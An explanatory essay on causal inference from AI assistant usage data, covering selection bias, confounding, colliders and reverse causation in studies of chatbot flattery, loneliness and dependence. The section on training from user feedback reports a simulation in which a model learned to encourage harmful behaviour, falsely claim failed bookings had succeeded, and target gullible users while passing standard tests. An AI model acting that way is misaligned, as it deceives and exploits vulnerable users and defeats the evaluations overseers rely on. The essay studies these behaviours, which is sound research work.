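# Selection bias and confounding when inferring AI manipulation from observational usage data

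## What must be shown before usage data count as evidence of manipulation

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude keep usage data, including chat logs, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, time spent, return visits, cancellations and answers to surveys inside the product. These companies and outside researchers now search the data for signs that assistants flatter their users, feed their delusions or steer them in ways they would reject if they understood what was going on. The data are useful for this because they come from very large numbers of real people with real problems. But they are mostly observational, meaning that nobody randomly assigned people to assistants or topics. The claim that an assistant manipulates its users is a causal one, and it is hard to establish the cause of a pattern in observational data.

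In an invented example, a company releases a new version of its assistant in May. Each month a classifier (usually another language model, with written instructions on what to look for) reads a sample of conversations and flags those in which the assistant seems to distort the user's view of things. It flags 20 of every thousand conversations in April and 30 of every thousand by August. The new version may flatter people more than the old one did. But the company may also have gained users who want advice about their relationships, while earlier users wanted help with code. Longstanding users may have grown more trusting and started to disclose more. Or, if the sample consists of rated conversations, the people who used to press thumbs-down on broken code may have less to complain about, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the sample. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain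 and colleagues (2026) faced much the same problem with feedback data from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and could not attribute the rise to any single cause.

### What each kind of record leaves out

A chat log records what the user and the AI wrote, but not what the user believed beforehand, who else they spoke to, or whether they took the advice. Privacy rules limit the data further. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, but did not track users from one conversation to the next.

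Ratings add users' own judgments, but only from those who chose to rate, and only as they felt at the time. Ratings also lack a comparison, since a thumbs-up on a flattering reply doesn't show how the same person would have rated a frank one.

Data on time spent, returns and cancellations show what users did, but not why. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trained models for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal they recorded was whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, which they took as a sign of engaging and satisfactory content. It may well be, but a lonely user, or one confused by the reply, can also write back that quickly. Researchers can ask about loneliness or regret directly through surveys inside the product, but these reach only people who still use it and are willing to answer.

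Forum posts are a borderline case of usage data, since people write them about an assistant and not to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) catalogues what users wrote about ChatGPT's flattery, including their theories that it comes from the training method, a business decision to keep people engaged, or users' own appetite for agreement. A user can notice flattery, perhaps better than a classifier can, but nobody can tell from a chat window which of those causes produced it.

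### Four premises and an objection to each

To get from a pattern in such records to the conclusion that an assistant manipulates its users, one has to establish four things:

1. The assistant's behaviour changed, or differs from that of another assistant or version.
2. That behaviour changed what users believe, feel or do.
3. The change went against the users' interests.
4. It came about by manipulation, and not by honest persuasion or a user's considered wish to defer.

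Flagged conversations are weak evidence even that the assistant's behaviour changed, because the flags partly measure the user. Sharma and colleagues, for example, rate one kind of risk as severe when a user outsources many decisions and actions across different areas of life, so the same assistant would score worse with needier users. The classifier is also imprecise. Over 95% of its labels fell within one step of a human's label on a four-step scale. That is accurate enough to tell harmless conversations from extreme ones, but less reassuring at the border between "mild" and "moderate", where conversations start to count as flagged.

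Even if the assistant did change, a reply that endorses a user's suspicion of their brother may not have altered that suspicion, since the user already had it. Sharma and colleagues looked for traces of real effects, such as users who reported sending a message that the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. In 0.048% of conversations they found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted against their own values. They reasonably regard these figures as probable lower bounds, because most people never come back to report what happened. But the figures can also overstate the assistant's effect, because someone who sent an angry message it drafted might otherwise have written one themselves, and a transcript doesn't record what they would have done without the assistant.

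Whether a change goes against someone's interests is partly a question of values, on which the user and the researcher may differ. User ratings can't reliably settle it, because people who are still fooled may be satisfied. In Claude's feedback data, conversations with signs of misaligned actions (often expressions of regret) drew a smaller share of thumbs-up than average, but conversations in which users had apparently taken on false beliefs drew a larger share. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest asking people in advance what they want for themselves, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This ties the judgement to the user's own aims, though the platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers.

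An assistant's influence can be harmful but honest, as when it talks someone into a bad investment using accurate facts and openly stated reasoning. Users may also knowingly choose to let the assistant decide for them. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not in itself a sign of disempowerment and that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they cede authority. In a transcript, "tell me what to do" looks the same whether the user has weighed the matter and delegated it or has come to distrust their own judgement through months of conversation.

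### Manipulation, sycophancy and disempowerment potential

Distinguishing manipulation from honest influence requires a definition, and there is no agreed one. Carroll and colleagues sort the candidate definitions along four axes. Incentive means that influencing people raises the reward the system receives in training. Intent means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, though they add that this does not imply it has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They leave harm partly open, since it depends on what one compares the outcome with, and people change anyway.

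All four are hard to apply. A system can have an incentive and never act on it. A language model's intent is hard to establish, and the substitutes for it can give conflicting results. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, lists several: the designers' intention, the intention of the product, the user's intention, or foreseeable effects. A chatbot whose designers meant well could still count as manipulative if judged by its foreseeable effects.

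Covertness looks more promising, and Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and coercion if the person knows about it and does not assent. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman object in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that this test misses guilt trips, which are a classic case of manipulation and often quite open. The objection seems right, since a companion app that answers "goodbye" with a wounded plea to stay conceals very little. To cover such cases, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. In AI assistants, it usually occurs because training or product incentives reward it. Under this definition, concealment is common but not necessary. Deception is one form of manipulation among several, and an assistant can also manipulate with true statements.

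Sycophancy, a narrower concept, means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. One can often judge it from the reply alone, provided one checks whether the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a fault only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. A reply can be sycophantic without bypassing the user's judgement, as when the user dismisses an unwarranted compliment.

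Anthropic says a conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it risks distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health. This control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. Counting such conversations therefore measures how often risky situations occur, and the number can rise because more people bring serious problems to an assistant that handles them well.

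### The effect of what, compared with what

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. Let Y be some outcome for person *i*, say how sure they are, a month from now, that a colleague is plotting against them. Each person has one potential outcome under the new version of an assistant and another under the old, and the average effect of the new version is

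average effect = E[Y*ᵢ*(new) − Y*ᵢ*(old)]

where E stands for the average over everyone. Nobody ever observes both terms for the same person. Random assignment gets round the problem, because a coin flip makes the two groups alike on average in temperament, troubles and everything else. The old-version group can then stand in for what the new-version group would have done.

A study's estimand is the quantity it tries to measure, and changing what is in the brackets changes the estimand. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) lists estimands for experiments with chatbots, five of which matter most for claims about manipulation.

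| Effect of | Question | Does randomising versions answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What happens to people in the new-version group, whether or not they use it? | Yes |
| Version, or "policy" | What happens if the new version runs the conversations? | Yes, if people use the version they get and it stays the same |
| Whole conversation | What would this person think after that conversation and not this one? | No, because the user helps to write it |
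| Conversational feature | What does flattery do, with all else equal? | No, because flattery comes bundled with warmth, length and topic |
| Cumulative exposure | What do fifty flattering replies do that five do not? | No, because the user also influences the count, and the bundling remains |

A policy here means the whole rule an assistant uses to produce its next message from the conversation so far, including the model, its hidden instructions and its settings. A company that switches on a memory feature has in effect released a new policy, even if the underlying model is the same. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

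Fresh and Shin use an example about politeness to show why randomly assigning people to chatbots does not randomize the content of their conversations. A researcher randomly assigns people to discuss politics with a civil or an uncivil chatbot, then asks how they regard democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to the uncivil chatbot, which opens both conversations in the same way. The therapist calms things down, and an outsider reading the transcript would find little incivility. The troll replies with an insult, and the exchange escalates. Although their assignment was random, the incivility they experienced depended on their characters, which probably also shape what they think of democratic institutions. Comparing participants by the rudeness of their transcripts would therefore mix the effect of rudeness with existing differences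 between therapists and trolls.

Most research on chat logs has the same problem as the rudeness example, with flattery in place of rudeness. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting users' picture of reality, the dominant pattern was for users to seek validation, receive it from the assistant, then build on it and ask for more. The number of flattering replies in such a transcript therefore depends on both the assistant's behaviour and the user's. The meaning of a phrase also depends on context. Fresh and Shin point out that "I understand your concern" can sound sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a dismissive one, so a tally of validating phrases may combine quite different treatments.

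One proposed remedy is to randomise replies within the conversation. At a chosen point, the system picks the next reply at random from a set of candidates, such as a validating one and a challenging one. This breaks much of the link between the user's character and the reply they receive. However, the experiment measures the effect of that reply only at that kind of moment, and the validating and challenging replies may still differ in tone or length.

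The effect of a model version can also be measured in two ways. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, distinguishes comparing two models on the same prompts from comparing them on the prompts that each model's own users go on to write. In Li's example, two models draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones, against 30% for the other. Its first drafts are so good that most of its users move on to difficult requests, and over two rounds it succeeds 81% of the time, against 87% for the worse model. The same could happen with flagged conversations. People may confide more painful things in a version they trust more, so it may be flagged more often while handling each of these conversations better than its predecessor.

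### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether to adjust for a third factor depends on how it relates to the cause and the outcome. A confounder affects both. For example, a break-up may make someone miserable and also lead them to have long evening talks with a chatbot, so that heavy users look worse off than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on them. Comparing heavy and light users who have all had a recent break-up removes that part of the difference.

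A mediator is a variable on the path from cause to outcome. Suppose a more flattering version of a chatbot keeps people chatting later into the night, and they lose sleep. Chatting time is then a mediator. An analyst who compares only users with equal chatting time, to make the comparison fair, will miss the sleep loss caused by longer chatting, which is the harm the study was meant to detect.

A collider is something that two other factors both affect, and selecting cases by it can make those factors look related when they aren't. Whether a user rates a conversation can be a collider. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, the assistant flatters in half and the user is in distress in half, with no connection between the two, so each of the four combinations has 250 conversations. Users rate 20% of the conversations that involve flattery, distress or both, and 2% of the rest. The feedback data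 then contain 50 conversations with both, 50 with flattery alone, 50 with distress alone and 5 with neither. Users are in distress in 50 of the 100 rated conversations with flattery (50%) and in 50 of the 55 without it (91%). An analyst who has only the ratings would wrongly conclude that flattered users are less likely to be in distress.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for rated conversations. That finding is open to the same kind of error. The direction of any error depends on who chooses to rate, which cannot be determined from the ratings alone.

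### Why training on user feedback raises the suspicion

The way companies train assistants gives a reason to look for manipulation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model first learns from text and then from people's judgements of its answers. If those people are its users, the model can raise its score by serving them well or by manipulating them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this in simulation. They repeatedly had a small safety-trained model talk to users played by other language models, then trained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user wanted encouragement. When it acted as a booking assistant and the booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the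 booking had succeeded. After the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to manipulate users without flattery, by talking them out of the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users exploitable, by giving them gullible or dependent characters. The model learned to pick those users out and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity matched the original model's. No real person took part, so the experiment shows what such training can produce, but not how often products behave this way.

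Since then, practice has moved closer to the simulation. Nie and colleagues trained Meta's characters mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, but they also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In seven-day randomised tests, seven of eight new models raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Either more engaging conversation or exploitation would produce such a gain. This worry became widely known after OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew in April 2025.

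Evidence that preference training causes sycophancy has become more mixed. Earlier work linking the two was mostly observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), and did not separate the possible causes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. This weakens the claim that human approval is the main source of flattery. It is less informative about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users, because these models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers.

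Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak general preference for agreement in three datasets of human judgements. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more validating answer had a 23-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It had a slight disadvantage in a dataset from recruited annotators in five countries. The datasets differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the concern that users reward flattery that a more detached judge would mark down.

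If a deployed assistant learned to target a few people, the harm would barely show up in averages. For example, if everyone chats equally often, an assistant that gives harmful replies in half its conversations with 2% of users does so in 1% of all conversations. The logs would show these replies concentrated among vulnerable users, but the same pattern would appear if the assistant treated everyone alike and vulnerable people more often asked for the replies that harm them.

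## Self-selection of vulnerable people into heavy use

Vulnerable people may use an assistant heavily because they became hooked on it, or because they were already struggling when they found it. Self-selection means that people sort themselves into a group, such as heavy users, for reasons related to the outcome being studied. A lonely person, for example, has fewer people to talk to and may chat with an assistant for longer.

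The resulting gap between heavy and light users can be large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 are lonely, and 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others become heavy users. There are then 140 heavy users, of whom 60, or 43%, are lonely. Of the 860 light users, 140, or 16%, are lonely. Heavy users are more than two and a half times as likely to be lonely, even though the assistant has made nobody lonelier.

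Any such gap has two parts. Let Y(heavy) be a person's outcome if they use the assistant heavily, and Y(light) their outcome if they use it lightly. Then

observed gap = effect of heavy use on heavy users + difference that would exist anyway

= E[Y(heavy) − Y(light) | heavy users] + (E[Y(light) | heavy users] − E[Y(light) | light users])

where the upright bar means "among". In the example the effect is zero, and selection accounts for all 27 percentage points. Usage data reveal only the total, because they don't record how lonely the heavy users would have been if they had used the assistant lightly.

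Selection and the assistant's effect can also work in opposite directions. Suppose that chatting relieves the loneliness of 10 of the 60 lonely heavy users. Then 50 of the 140 heavy users, or 36%, are lonely. That is still more than double the figure for light users, so the assistant looks harmful even though it has helped people. If contented people with free time chatted the most, selection would instead hide real harm.

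### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode with "control users". Advanced Voice Mode lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. Anyone whose voice messages on a given day put them among the top 1,000 users became a power user and stayed in that group for the rest of the study. The control users were a random sample of people who used the voice mode.

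Users chose how much to chat, so the control users are not comparable to a control group in a drug trial, where participants are assigned. A single day of exceptional use was enough to qualify someone as a power user, and some may have qualified on the night of a break-up.

In mid-November 2024 the researchers offered both groups a short survey in a pop-up window and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from control users. The two groups' answers differed surprisingly little. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them. Only a minority of either group thought of it as a friend or preferred it to human company. The researchers acknowledge that people chose whether to answer. The pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice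 mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed people who never used the website.

The conversations themselves differed more. The researchers ran 25 automatic classifiers over transcripts to detect affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Every classifier flagged power users' conversations more often than control users', and a few, including the one for pet names, did so more than twice as often. But these flags, too, partly reflect the user's own behavior, since the user may have asked for the pet name. A longer conversation also gives a classifier more text to flag, so if power users have longer conversations, length would account for part of the difference.

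Most of the roughly 6,000 power users, who spoke mostly English, triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The classifiers were triggered regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a small number of people in more than half of their conversations. An average over all power users therefore describes almost none of them. Manipulation would matter most for the users flagged most often, but they are also the most likely to have arrived with a particular need.

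Phang and colleagues write that a purely observational study does not let them connect the model's behaviour directly to patterns of use. They also followed power users over time, and when someone's conversations grew more emotional, they could not tell whether the cause was the model or something outside it, such as an event in the person's life.

### What the four-week trial randomised

The same researchers also ran a trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study and earned $100.

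The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant and professional one. They also randomly assigned each person one of three tasks. Some received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. Each of the nine resulting conditions had about 109 people.

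Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness
- socialisation, meaning contact with family and friends
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- problematic use, meaning use that resembles a compulsion

The researchers randomly assigned chatbot versions and tasks, so a later difference between the conditions is evidence of an effect, although dropout could bias the comparison because only 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the trial. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond a required five minutes a day. Most stayed close to the minimum, and the average was 5.32 minutes a day, while the heaviest user averaged just under 28. Comparisons between heavy and light users are therefore observational, even though the trial is an experiment on voice and task.

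The most direct evidence of self-selection comes from comparing a randomized trial of ChatGPT with ordinary use. Phang and colleagues first ran their classifiers on about 400,000 ordinary conversations, and most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues. The classifiers for the assistant's own messages flagged text more often than either of the two voice versions. The researchers infer that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. Trial participants may have behaved unnaturally, since they were paid and nearly 70% had never used voice mode. Even so, it is hard to explain why such a large gap almost disappeared under random assignment without a good deal of selection.

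The trial's design also limits what its randomised comparisons can show. Participants in the voice conditions could still type, which blurs the contrast with text. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks and also socialised less, but people's lives change over a month anyway, and without a group that used no chatbot, it is impossible to tell how much of either change came from ChatGPT.

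### Adjusting for time spent

In the first version of their results, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues compared the conditions after adjusting for how long each person had used the chatbot. Voice then appeared beneficial, as participants with either voice were less lonely, less dependent and had less problematic use than participants with text. This advantage weakened with longer use, and people who spent a lot of time with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

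In the abstract of a revised version, Fang and colleagues instead report no significant effect of the conditions on the outcomes, and worse outcomes among participants who chose to use the chatbot more. They do not explain the change in the abstract.

Time spent is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the assistant can change it. The conditions did change it, and the most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task. Adjusting for such a variable can make an effect appear where none exists. In another invented example, 1,000 people are randomly assigned to text and 1,000 to voice. In each group, 200 people are lonely throughout, so voice has no effect on loneliness. With text, 30% of the lonely and 10% of the rest become long users, as before. Voice is more fun, which raises both figures by 20 percentage points.

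| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely among everyone | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Lonely among long users | 60 of 140 (43%) | 100 of 340 (29%) |
| Lonely among short users | 140 of 860 (16%) | 100 of 660 (15%) |

Voice users are less lonely than text users among both the long users and the short users. Anyone who adjusts for time spent will therefore conclude that voice relieves loneliness, although the top row shows that it has no effect. People who chat at length by text tend to have a particular reason to, such as loneliness. Many people chat at length by voice simply because they enjoy it, so lonely people make up a smaller share of the long voice users. In the terms of the previous section, time spent is a collider, because both the version and the user's loneliness affect it.

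If an engaging voice makes people lonelier by keeping them at home talking to it, the same adjustment can also hide that harm, as with the lost sleep in the earlier example.

A related problem affects two of the four outcomes. The researchers measured loneliness and socialisation at the very start, but first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had used their assigned version for a week. Adjusting for these "starting" values therefore means adjusting for something the version could already have changed. In the first version of the results, people with high dependence or problematic use at the end of week one improved more with the engaging voice than with text. That may be a real benefit to vulnerable people, but the assigned version may have contributed to their high scores.

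The safer analysis compares everyone by the condition they were assigned to, whatever they then did, and adjusts only for things measured beforehand. With about 327 people per version, a comparison of two versions can fairly reliably detect a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, or a smaller one after adjustment for starting scores. The null result in the revised abstract therefore makes a large average effect of voice unlikely over four weeks of light use. It is much weaker evidence about the few people in the tail, since harm to them would barely change the average.

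The finding that people who used the chatbot more did worse appears in both versions of the results, but it is observational. According to the MIT Media Lab's own summary of the research, the design does not allow the team to establish causation for personal factors or duration of use. Measuring the effect of usage time would require randomising it, for instance by giving some accounts a daily limit.

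Selection is visible inside the trial, but it is weak. Phang and colleagues report three correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. People who socialised less at the start used the chatbot slightly more (−0.09), and people who used it more saw their socialising decline (−0.217). But people who socialised less at the start tended, if anything, to improve (−0.069). This last result seems to contradict the other two, and the researchers suggest it may be regression to the mean, in which someone who scores unusually low once tends to score nearer the average next time, even if nothing has happened in between.

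These figures allow a rough check on the idea that unsociable people chatted more and would have declined anyway. If starting socialisation were the only link between time spent and later change, the correlation between those two would be the product of their correlations with starting socialisation, −0.09 × −0.069, or about +0.006, which is tiny and has the wrong sign. Starting socialisation, at least as the questionnaire measured it, therefore explains none of the decline among heavier users. Chatting may have displaced time with other people, an unmeasured trait may have led to both more chatting and less socialising, or participants may have chatted more because their social lives were already shrinking during those four weeks.

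### Companionship on Character.AI

The selection problem is worse on companion apps because people come to them looking for a relationship. Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, partners, mentors or therapists. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States and obtained chat histories from 237 of them. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it measured use and well-being at one point in time.

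In this sample, more intense use was in itself associated with *higher* self-reported well-being (regression coefficient 0.27). This is weak evidence that the chatbots helped. The intensity scale covers time spent and the number of chatbots used, but most of its items are about emotional connection and the place of chatbots in daily life, and people inclined to give positive answers may score high on both questionnaires. The association also disappeared in the donated chat histories. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that heavy users are always less happy than other users.

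Companionship showed the opposite pattern. About 12% of participants named it as their main reason for using chatbots, and they reported lower well-being than the rest, with a coefficient of −0.48. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots more intensely or disclosed more about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to come for companionship, which is direct evidence of selection. Single people, however, were slightly less likely to do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relying on chatbots may build a habit of turning to them instead of people, or that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them intensely. They say the data cannot establish causality.

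The size of the association also depends heavily on what the researchers hold constant. The estimate of −0.48 comes from a model that adjusts for intensity of use. Two other models leave out intensity. The estimate is −0.28 in the one that includes self-disclosure and −0.22 in the one that includes the size of the person's social network. Adjusting for network size makes sense because a small network probably comes before the decision to seek companionship from a chatbot, although heavy use could also shrink the network. Adjusting for intensity is more doubtful. Someone who wants a companion will probably talk to the chatbot more, so intensity is partly a result of the motive whose effect the model is supposed to isolate. The largest of the three estimates is therefore the most exposed to the problem that adjusting for time spent creates in the ChatGPT trial.

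The question about participants' main motive may also have misclassified some of them. When participants described their relationship with their chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", including nearly half of those who had given a main reason other than companionship. The 12% who chose companionship may therefore differ from the others in how readily they admit to being lonely, as well as in how they use the app. But participants whose descriptions mentioned companionship also had lower well-being, with a smaller coefficient of −0.32, and so did those with a larger share of companionship in their chat histories (−0.27). Because all three measures agree, the association is less likely to be an artefact of one survey question. The agreement doesn't help to separate selection from harm, because unhappy people seeking company could produce all three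 patterns.

### When selection and harm occur together

Selection and harm can both be present, although people sometimes treat them as rival explanations. The decomposition adds the two terms, and both can be positive, so evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots does not show that chatbots do them no damage. The people most drawn to a product may also be the people it hurts most, as with gambling.

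Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 users are vulnerable and that, as before, 30% of the vulnerable and 10% of the rest become heavy users. With light use, 10% of vulnerable people and 2% of the others have a mental health crisis in a given year. Heavy use doubles the risk for vulnerable people, to 20%, and has no effect on anyone else. Of the 1,400 heavy users, 136 have a crisis (9.7%), compared with 284 of the 8,600 light users (3.3%). A critic could correctly object that heavy users were more vulnerable to begin with, but that accounts for only 2.1 of the 6.4 percentage points between the two groups. The other 4.3 points are the effect of heavy use, which caused 60 of the 136 crises among heavy users.

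In this example, selection also increases the average harm among heavy users. If the company made a random cross-section of users chat heavily, crises would rise by only 2 percentage points, because only one person in five is vulnerable. Among the people who actually chat heavily, the rise is 4.3 points, because nearly half of them are vulnerable. A trial that recruits ordinary people and assigns them a chatbot estimates an effect closer to the lower figure, so even a sound trial can understate the harm to people who would have sought out the product on their own.

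*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a 21-day randomised trial, found that a companion chatbot had no significant impact on people's social health or relationships. Participants with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. This fits the idea that a null average result can hide effects on a susceptible minority. However, the researchers did not randomise how human-like the chatbot seemed, and someone who has grown attached to a chatbot may just be more willing to say that it has changed their life.

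Studies that survey the same people more than once offer some support for both self-selection and an effect of chatbot use. In a panel study described by PsyPost, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that use predicted further isolation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which followed Character.AI users for twelve months, found that sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being.

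Even a proven effect of heavy use would not show manipulation, since people can also lose friends by spending hours on a video game. A company that wants to know whether its assistant exploits vulnerable people has to examine how the assistant responds to them, and whether it would respond differently to someone else who wrote the same thing.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers cannot rule out an unmeasured confounder, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result away. In the ChatGPT trial, time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising. If heavier use had no effect and a single hidden trait produced the whole correlation, the trait's correlations with those two variables would have to multiply to −0.217. If both were equally strong, each would be about 0.47 in size. Starting socialisation,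 the most obvious candidate, had a correlation of only 0.09 in size with time spent, so the hidden trait's link to time spent would have to be about five times as strong. This is some evidence against a fixed trait as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against something that happened during the trial, such as a bereavement or a new job.

For outcomes that people either have or don't have, epidemiologists often use a measure called the E-value. Let *a* be how many times as common the confounder is among heavy users as among light users, and let *b* be how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. Such a confounder can produce a risk ratio of at most

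*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

between the two groups when use has no effect. The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal and just large enough to account for the observed risk ratio *R*:

E-value = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1))

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025, according to MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds*. About one in ten used generative AI daily, and their odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Could daily AI chatbot use be linked to higher depression symptoms?* (2026).

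Treating that figure as a risk ratio of 1.3 gives an E-value of 1.3 + √0.39, or about 1.9. A confounder could fully explain the association if it were 1.9 times as common among daily users and multiplied the risk of depression by 1.9, beyond what the researchers had already adjusted for. The real threshold is lower, because odds ratios exaggerate risk ratios when an outcome is fairly common. Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, which will be lower still.

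An E-value of 1.9 offers little protection against confounding. A confounder could explain the association without being linked equally strongly to daily use and depression. If it were 1.5 times as common among daily users, it would have to multiply the risk of depression by 3.25. A history of depression could easily do that, and it's plausible that people with such a history turn to chatbots somewhat more often.

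A high E-value can also be falsely reassuring. In the example at the start of this section, selection explained the whole association between heavy use and loneliness. Heavy users were 2.6 times as likely to be lonely as light users, which gives an E-value of 4.7. An analyst might rule out selection because few social or medical factors are that strongly related to both chatting and loneliness. But the confounder was earlier loneliness, which predicted later loneliness perfectly because chatting changed nobody. When *b* is that large, *a* needs to be only 2.6 to explain the association. In studies of distress, the most likely confounder is earlier distress, so a survey that never measured it can have a high E-value even if its result reflects selection.

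## Reverse causation between distress and chatbot use

Researchers have to survey the same people more than once to measure earlier distress and check whether it explains a link between chatbot use and loneliness. Repeated surveys also help with reverse causation, in which the outcome produces the supposed cause. Chatbots may make people lonely, but people may also use them because they feel lonely.

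Reverse causation is different from confounding by a fixed trait that drives both loneliness and chatbot use. A shy person may be lonelier than most people all their life and prefer typing to talking, even if neither affects the other. If loneliness drives the chatting, this person would chat less after making a close friend, but if shyness drives both separately, they would chat as much as before. Taking the chatbot away would not make them less lonely in either case.

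### Why one survey cannot show the direction

In the previous section's example, 30% of 200 lonely people and 10% of 800 others became heavy users, and chatting made nobody lonelier. A survey of these 1,000 people would find 60 lonely heavy users, 80 other heavy users, 140 lonely light users and 720 other light users.

The opposite process can produce the same numbers. Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff gives 140 of them a chatbot subscription by lottery, and they become heavy users. Chatting makes some of them lonely, and a year later 60 of the 140 are lonely, compared with 140 of the other 860. A survey would again find groups of 60, 80, 140 and 720. No statistical method can tell the two cases apart using only these four numbers, because the numbers don't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. The survey of 1,131 Character.AI users described earlier has this problem,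 since it measured use and well-being only once.

Surveying the same people again a few months later would help show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. If loneliness makes people use chatbots more, then among people who used them equally in January, the lonelier ones should use them more in May. If chatbot use makes people lonelier, then among people who were equally lonely in January, the heavier users should be lonelier in May.

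### How a cross-lagged panel model works

Psychologists often test both predictions together with a cross-lagged panel model. A panel is a group of people who answer the same questions repeatedly, and each round of questions is a wave. The model consists of two regressions:

loneliness in May = *a* + *b* × loneliness in January + *c* × chatting in January + error

chatting in May = *d* + *e* × chatting in January + *f* × loneliness in January + error

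The coefficients *b* and *e* measure persistence, the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely and of heavy users to stay heavy users. The cross-lagged coefficients are *c* and *f*. The coefficient *c* is the extra loneliness in May associated with one more unit of chatting in January, among people who were equally lonely in January. If reverse causation fully explains the link between loneliness and chatting, *f* should be positive and *c* close to zero.

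This model has long been the standard choice for studying how two things influence each other over time. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) reports that it made up more than 90% of the models used for this purpose in a review of 270 articles. However, it also tends to indicate effects that don't exist.

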